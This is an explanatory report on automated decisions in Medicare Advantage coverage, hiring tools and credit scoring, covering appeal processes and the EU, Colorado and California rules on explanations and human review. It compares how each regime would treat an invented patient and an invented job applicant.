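A patient whose plan is ending a nursing-facility stay gets a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, normally at least two days before payment stops. The patient can then use a fast-track appeal:

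| Stage | Who decides | Deadline to ask | Time for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast-track appeal | An independent review organisation under contract with Medicare | Noon on the day before coverage ends | Usually by the day coverage ends |
| Reconsideration | The same organisation | 60 days after its first decision | 14 days |
| Hearing | An administrative law judge at HHS | 60 days | Can take months |
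| Further review | The Medicare Appeals Council | 60 days | Can take months |
| Lawsuit | A federal district court | 60 days | No fixed limit |

The hearing and the lawsuit are available only if enough money is at stake.

The invented patient with the broken hip, whose notice came on day 15, has until noon on day 16 to appeal by calling the review organisation. If he does, his plan must send him a detailed explanation of its decision. Patients get this explanation only if they appeal, so he has to decide whether to challenge the plan before he knows its full reasons.

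If the patient calls in time, the appeal could work well. The reviewer can read the physiotherapist's notes about the stairs, and the patient can explain that his wife has died. If he wins, the plan must keep paying, but it can review his case again and send another notice. If he loses, he can appeal to the next stage, but he must pay for any further days himself unless he eventually wins.

Appeals against a refusal of prior authorisation work differently. The plan has seven days to decide on a standard request, or 72 hours on an urgent one. If it refuses, the patient has 65 days to ask it to reconsider. If the denial was based on medical necessity, a doctor who wasn't involved in the first decision must review it. The plan has 30 days to reconsider a standard request for care, or 72 hours if it is urgent. If it still refuses, it must send the case to an outside reviewer without the patient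 having to ask. After that, the patient can appeal to the judge, the council and the court.

### Who appeals, and why so few

Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions in 2023 and denied 3.2 million requests, according to figures from the health research organisation KFF that Potter cites. About 12% of the denials led to an appeal, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. So insurers reversed roughly one denial in ten, and about 2.8 million denials went unchallenged. These figures cover many kinds of care and mainly concern approval in advance, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a plan ends a nursing-facility stay.

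The 12% is also about 60 times the 0.2% appeal rate alleged in the lawsuit. That lower rate matches one KFF has published for denied claims in HealthCare.gov plans, which mostly cover people under 65, so it may not describe UnitedHealth's Medicare members.

There is less evidence on why people don't appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, about six in ten insured adults didn't know they had a legal right to appeal. Patients leaving hospital also have to act quickly while they are ill, and someone who can't afford to stay in a facility may go home before a long appeal could help. Some people accept a denial because they agree with it, or because their doctor can offer another treatment. A plan could learn more by calling a random sample of members who didn't appeal and asking why.

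### Cigna's bulk denials

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna's system, PxDx, compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. Doctors could deny claims that didn't match in batches, without opening the patients' files.

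Cigna's doctors formally approved every denial, but they had no time to consider whether a particular patient had an unusual reason for needing the test. This goes further than automation bias, in which doctors defer to software, because the Cigna doctors had no chance to form a judgement.

Cigna said PxDx was a simple way to speed up payment for routine, low-cost tests and did not use AI. It also said the system didn't stop anyone from getting care, because it processed claims for treatment patients had already received. Those patients could still get an unexpected bill. A lawsuit over the system, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, has been in federal court in California since July 2023 (Albarazi, 2026, *The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026*). Potter reports that Cigna was still fighting it in September 2026.

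An audit trail that records only the doctor's name and a timestamp would make these reviews look proper. Even an insurer that forbids batch approval should check how long doctors spend on each file, because a doctor can click through files one by one just as carelessly.

### The insurers' case for automation

Insurers argue that some review is necessary because Medicare shouldn't pay for care that patients don't need. UnitedHealth notes that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs, and that plans are expected to review care under Medicare's rules. A patient who stays in a facility too long also loses time at home and may catch an infection. A good estimate of the discharge date gives the family time to install a ramp or arrange a carer.

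The number of requests is another argument for automation. Spending ten minutes on each of the 50 million decisions would occupy about 4,200 people full-time, while software can approve a straightforward request in seconds. In 2025, large insurers pledged to answer at least 80% of complete electronic requests in real time by 2027. But insurers' own rules create much of this work. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, handled fewer than 400,000 prior authorisation requests in 2023.

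The case for automation is strongest when the software can only approve care, because its mistakes then cost the insurer money rather than sending home a patient who can't climb the stairs. But letting software handle the easy approvals helps patients only if the reviewers of the remaining requests have enough time and are free to approve them.

### Federal and state limits

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and consider each patient's circumstances. A doctor or another suitable health professional must review a denial based on medical necessity. In guidance the following month, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained that a plan may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay but can't end coverage on the prediction alone. The plan must look at the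 patient's current condition.

Under these rules, the plan couldn't stop paying for the care of the man with the broken hip if the only reason in his file was "predicted date reached". A violation would be harder to prove if a doctor had added a standard sentence about his progress. CMS proposed a further rule on AI in Medicare Advantage in late 2024 but left it out of the final version in April 2025.

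California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It lets insurers review care with AI, but the tool must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only group data. Only a doctor or another qualified professional can deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. State regulators can inspect the tools.

Other states have since passed similar laws. Texas forbids the companies that review care from using an automated system to make any part of a denial decision. Arizona requires a medical director to use independent judgement and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. Nebraska doesn't allow AI to be the sole basis for a denial. Maryland also requires insurers to report whether they used AI or other software in their denials, which lets its regulator look for patterns.

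These laws do little for patients like Lokken. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, for much the same reason that Tunheim dismissed most of the families' claims. SB 1120 may protect a Californian with employer insurance only until they join a Medicare Advantage plan at 65.

### Medicare's own AI pilot

In January 2026 CMS began to use AI for prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required such approval before. The programme, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, is due to run for six years in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It excludes emergency care and covers a short list of treatments that CMS considers prone to overuse or fraud, such as skin substitutes for wounds, some implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees.

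CMS pays the technology companies that run the reviews a share of the money they save Medicare. This gives them a reason to find wasteful care, but also to refuse care that patients need. If a company received 15% of the savings, refusing a $10,000 implant could earn it $1,500.

CMS has added several safeguards. A qualified clinician must make any decision to refuse a request, and CMS adjusts the companies' payments based on the quality of their work. A doctor whose request is refused can resubmit it with more evidence as often as needed. The doctor can also provide the treatment without approval and appeal if Medicare refuses to pay, though the doctor or patient may then have to cover the cost.

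In Texas, clinicians under WISeR approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not, which suggests that they do more than confirm the software's findings. A Cigna-style process would have refused nearly all of those requests. But the figures don't show whether the clinicians' refusals were right, or how many of the AI's approvals were for treatment that patients didn't need. CMS could find out by having independent doctors with no share in the savings re-review a random sample of those refusals and approvals.

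## Legal rights to an explanation and a human review

The patient with the broken hip can appeal because Medicare has its own appeals system. The army dispatcher has no equivalent federal right unless the courts decide that her score is a consumer report. The European Union has given people rights over many kinds of automated decision since 2018, and Colorado and California are due to follow in January 2027. European law bans some automated decisions, with exceptions, while Colorado and California allow such decisions but require organisations to tell people about them and, in many cases, to offer a way to object.

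### When a decision is "solely automated"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The right applies only to decisions that have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the example of online recruiting without human intervention.

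An organisation can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions based on health data need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

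At the freight company, the software rejected the dispatcher without anyone opening her résumé, so the decision was solely automated. If a recruiter had read all 200 résumés and treated the score as one criterion among several, Article 22 would probably not have applied. This gives companies a reason to add a person to the process, even one who does very little. But under guidelines that EU privacy regulators adopted in 2018, the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. Article 22 would therefore still apply if a recruiter just selected the 130 lowest scores and clicked "reject".

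The company might argue instead that it had to automate. The guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applicants may need software to make a shortlist, but one person can read 200 résumés in a few days.

### When the score is itself the decision

Often one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the EU (2023) considered this in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

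The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have owed the woman an explanation, and the bank couldn't have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

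The same reasoning could cover a hiring tool if recruiters nearly always reject people with low scores. But SCHUFA runs its own scoring business, while a vendor often handles applicants' data on an employer's instructions. The employer is then responsible for answering the applicant and has to get the information from the vendor. If the employer's records showed that a recruiter had interviewed 40 of the 130 applicants who scored below 70, it would be hard to argue that the score had decided their cases.

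### What an explanation must contain

In the case that led to the second ruling, a mobile operator refused an Austrian woman, known in court as CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that showed very good credit, which contradicted the reason for the refusal.

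In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that people have a right to an explanation, in a form they can understand, of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. A complex formula doesn't satisfy this, and neither does a description of every step. It could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had instead thought the agency should give CK the formula, the value it had assigned to each fact about her, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

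A good explanation for the dispatcher might be, "We recorded no dispatching experience. With six years, you would have scored 77." She could see the mistake at once, and the vendor would not have to reveal its formula.

If a company believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it must give the protected information to the privacy regulator or a court, which decides how much the person can see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the court ruled that a country can't decide the question in advance. The regulator or a court can therefore check whether the agency's explanation is true, even if CK never sees the formula.

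### The AI Act's logs, oversight and explanations

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, systems that triage emergency patients, and medical devices that contain AI and need outside certification.

The maker must design a high-risk system to log events automatically, and both the maker and the organisation using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The design must also let the people overseeing the system understand its limits, guard against automation bias, and override or stop it. The organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

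Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person ask the organisation using an AI system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies to decisions made "on the basis of" the system's output, so an applicant could use it even if a recruiter made the final choice. It covers only uses listed in the Act, which include hiring and emergency triage. It doesn't cover a diagnostic device that is high-risk only because it needs certification. Article 86 doesn't give anyone a right to human review.

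Most of this is not yet in force. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the postponement became law in July 2026. Job applicants probably can't rely on Article 86 before December 2027 either, because it depends on the same high-risk classification.

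### The proposal to loosen Article 22

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the proposal as a move away from the general ban. The proposal would let a company call automation necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision, which is roughly the argument the freight company would need. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and human intervention a formality.

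The EU's data protection authorities also want to keep the prohibition, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. The member states' first compromise draft left Article 22 as it was, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). On October 21, 2026, the member states agreed on their negotiating position for the whole package. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that talks can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position, and that it has more than 1,000 amendments to consider. Cornelißen expects that position in February 2027. Until the two sides agree on a text, the current Article 22 applies.

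### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It would also have required a risk-management programme and regular impact assessments, which businesses criticised, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* describes the new law's main focus as notice and disclosure.

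The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions, including those on jobs, insurance and healthcare. A tool does this if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law therefore avoids the main weakness of Article 22, because it still applies when an employer has someone approve the ranking. Using AI only to summarise résumés for a person to read is exempt, although a summary can also shape the decision.

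An employer must tell applicants about the tool before using it, but a prominent public notice is enough, much as in New York City. If the tool contributes to a rejection, the employer has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's part in it in plain language. It must also explain how to find out the tool's name, version and developer, and the kinds and sources of data it used. An employer may withhold trade secrets but must say so.

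The applicant can then correct factual errors in her data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. She can also ask for a human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the law doesn't define. If a large employer rejects 10,000 people and 500 ask for a review, the reviews would take about 167 hours at 20 minutes each, or roughly a month of one person's time. The employer might call that unreasonable for a low-paid job. The 2024 law would generally have required appeals to allow human review if it was "technically feasible", and it is much harder for an employer to deny that a review is feasible.

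The law is more exact about the reviewer, who must:

- have the authority to approve, change or override the decision
- be trained for the review and consider the relevant evidence available, such as the résumé itself
- know the main factors behind the output and the tool's limits
- not default to the tool's answer.

For at least three years, employers must keep the records they need to show that they complied. The law gives version numbers and change logs as examples, but doesn't clearly require the inputs and output for each applicant. Vendors must keep their own records and tell employers about known limitations and important updates.

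Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, so applicants can't sue under this law. They can still sue under existing discrimination laws, under which the vendor may be liable for its share of the fault. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking it to court, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, based on an estimate that the work would take an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

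The attorney general must also write rules on explanations and reviews by January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect. The National Law Review warns companies that the final rules may arrive close to that date. A pending lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

### California's choice between an appeal and an opt-out

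The California Privacy Protection Agency finalised its rules on automated decisions in September 2025, and businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply. The rules apply to larger businesses that use software to make important decisions, including about hiring, without meaningful human involvement. A person counts as meaningfully involved if they know how to interpret the software's output, they consider other relevant information, and they have the authority to change the decision.

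A business must normally let people opt out before it uses the tool on them. It doesn't have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who considers whatever they submit and has the authority to overturn the decision. An employer is also exempt when the tool only assesses how well applicants would do the job, if it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Unlike Colorado's new law, that exception gives the employer a reason to validate the tool.

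An appeal would probably help the dispatcher more than an opt-out. Before applying, she had no reason to think the ranker would skip her army service, and she might have worried that opting out would make her look difficult. After the rejection, she would have a reason to object. An opt-out is better for someone who already knows that software tends to misread people like them, such as an applicant whose disability affects their speech in a recorded interview.

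### The rejected applicant under each law

Suppose the freight company is large enough for California's rules to apply, has chosen to offer an appeal there, and automatically rejects the dispatcher, who scored 58.

| | European Union | Colorado | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What she learns before the decision | That the company automates it, and the general logic | That the company uses such a tool | What the tool does and how to appeal |
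| What she learns afterwards | An explanation if she asks, normally within a month | The tool's role, within 30 days; more if she asks | An explanation if she asks, normally within 45 days |
| Who reviews the decision | A person acting for the company | A trained person, if commercially reasonable | A person who can interpret the output |
| What the reviewer can change | The decision | The decision | The decision |
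| Where she can go next | The privacy regulator or a court | The attorney general | The privacy agency or the attorney general |

The table assumes that the company can lawfully automate the decision in Europe. If none of the exceptions to Article 22 applies, the company has broken the law by rejecting her automatically, whether or not she complains.

Colorado is the only one of the three that requires the company to contact her with an explanation, which matters because she doesn't know that software scored her. But the explanation may not reveal the mistake. The company could tell her that the ranker used "work history from your résumé", and she would have to request her data separately to see "dispatching experience: 0 years".

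All three processes may also be too slow. None of these laws makes the company keep the job open, so by the time a reviewer finds the six missing years, another dispatcher may have started work. The reviewer could then apologise, correct her record and invite her to apply again.

### The patient under each law

The man with the broken hip would get far less from Colorado's law. It exempts health insurers and Colorado healthcare providers from nearly all its duties, except when they make employment decisions. They only have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, which they can include with their other notices. A hospital that uses a tool to decide who qualifies for financial help must explain the tool's role and tell patients how to request a correction or, where one is available, a review. The law exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees, and treats insurers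 as compliant if they are subject to the state's existing law on insurance algorithms. California's privacy law also excludes most patient records.

If the man lived in Europe, the insurer could first argue that a human made the decision, because its case manager saw the prediction on day 14 and sent the notice. He could reply that her only recorded reason was "predicted date reached", and that under the SCHUFA ruling the prediction was itself the decision. If he were right, the insurer would need his explicit consent or a suitable law to use his health data this way. He could also have the entry "wife at home" corrected, whether or not the decision was automated.

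But he has two days before payment stops, and the insurer would normally have a month to answer him. Article 22 doesn't require it to keep paying in the meantime. The AI Act's right to an explanation might not help either. That right covers tools that public authorities use to decide who can get healthcare services, but for private health insurance it covers only tools that assess risk and set prices.

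Medicare's fast-track appeal would serve him better than any of these general laws, none of which requires an outside reviewer at the first stage.

### When the reviewer simply agrees

To review the decision properly, a reviewer has to read the dispatcher's résumé rather than just confirm the score of 58. A reviewer who reads it may still think that other candidates are better, and the dispatcher would then get the same letter as if the reviewer had only confirmed the score.

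European courts have sometimes examined whether a person was really involved in a decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed over alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had made the decisions, but the court wasn't persuaded that their part was much more than symbolic. Uber, which had the records, had to show that the human involvement was real. European privacy regulators can also fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for violating people's rights under the GDPR.

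In Colorado, a reviewer who defaults to the score has not carried out the review the law requires. The dispatcher can report this to the attorney general, but the employer has the evidence she would need. The logs required by the AI Act will record what the system did, but may contain nothing about the reviewer's reasoning. They may also be deleted after six months, whereas employers in Colorado must keep their compliance records for three years.

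### Whether mandatory oversight protects flawed tools

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies and found they relied on people to catch software's mistakes, although the evidence suggests people are bad at this. The policies therefore make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty tools, because everyone can point to a human safeguard. They also shift blame from the people who chose the tool to the employee who was supposed to correct it.

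Suppose the ranker wrongly rejects 30 of the freight company's applicants, three of them ask for a review, and two of those succeed. The company can truthfully tell the public that every applicant can request a human review and that reviewers often overturn decisions. But the other 28 applicants remain rejected, and the ranker still skips the heading "Service".

Human review sometimes works. Jobindex's recruiters made an AI's suggestions more balanced, and Swedish radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it. But their employers gave the recruiters full CVs and the radiologists the original mammograms, and researchers measured the results in both cases. A law that requires oversight doesn't by itself create those conditions.

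Handling an appeal is also easier for the reviewer than routine oversight. Most experiments on automation bias tested people who had to spot an error unprompted, but the dispatcher would tell the reviewer exactly where to look. Green's evidence is therefore a stronger argument against relying on a recruiter who approves rankings all day than against relying on someone who answers complaints.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price add in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that there are reasons besides accuracy to involve a human, who can also take responsibility for a decision or treat the person it affects with dignity by listening to them. They argue that lawmakers should decide which role they want the human to play and design the system for it. A kind reviewer without the authority to change a decision might treat people with dignity but wouldn't protect them against errors.

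Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works, then submit the plan to public review. He doesn't want to remove the humans and keep the tools. The same requirements are reasonable for private employers, though they could do the testing without a public vote on each tool.

His criticism applies more to Colorado's new law than to its old one, because the legislature removed the duties to look for discrimination across all applicants but kept the right to request a review of an individual decision. The AI Act requires testing and risk management as well as oversight, so it will depend less on the reviewer once those duties apply.

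### How often people use these rights

Nobody appears to have published how many people invoke Article 22 each year, how many get a human review, or how many decisions change as a result. Court cases give only a rough idea. A 2022 report by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gathered more than 70 European court rulings, regulators' decisions and opinions on automated decisions. That is few for a law that covers hundreds of millions of people, but the total leaves out disputes that companies settled privately.

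The two leading cases also show how long it can take to enforce these rights. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained to her regulator in October 2018, and the EU court ruled in December 2023. CK won a final judgment in Austria in October 2019, but the agency gave her no further information and the city of Vienna refused to enforce the judgment. The EU court ruled more than five years later, and her case then had to return to Vienna. Both rulings established important rights for other people, but neither ordered anyone to give the women the loan or the phone contract.

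Medicare Advantage is the best comparison. Its patients have much stronger appeal rights and most appeals succeed, yet patients challenge few denials. Job applicants will probably use the new state rights even less at first, because many will have moved on to other jobs by the time they get an explanation.

Colorado's attorney general must report to the legislature on enforcement in January 2028 and January 2029. The reports will give the number of lawsuits and how often companies got a chance to fix violations, but they don't have to include how many applicants asked for a review or how many decisions changed. The attorney general could collect those figures by asking a sample of employers for their review records, which they will have to keep for three years.
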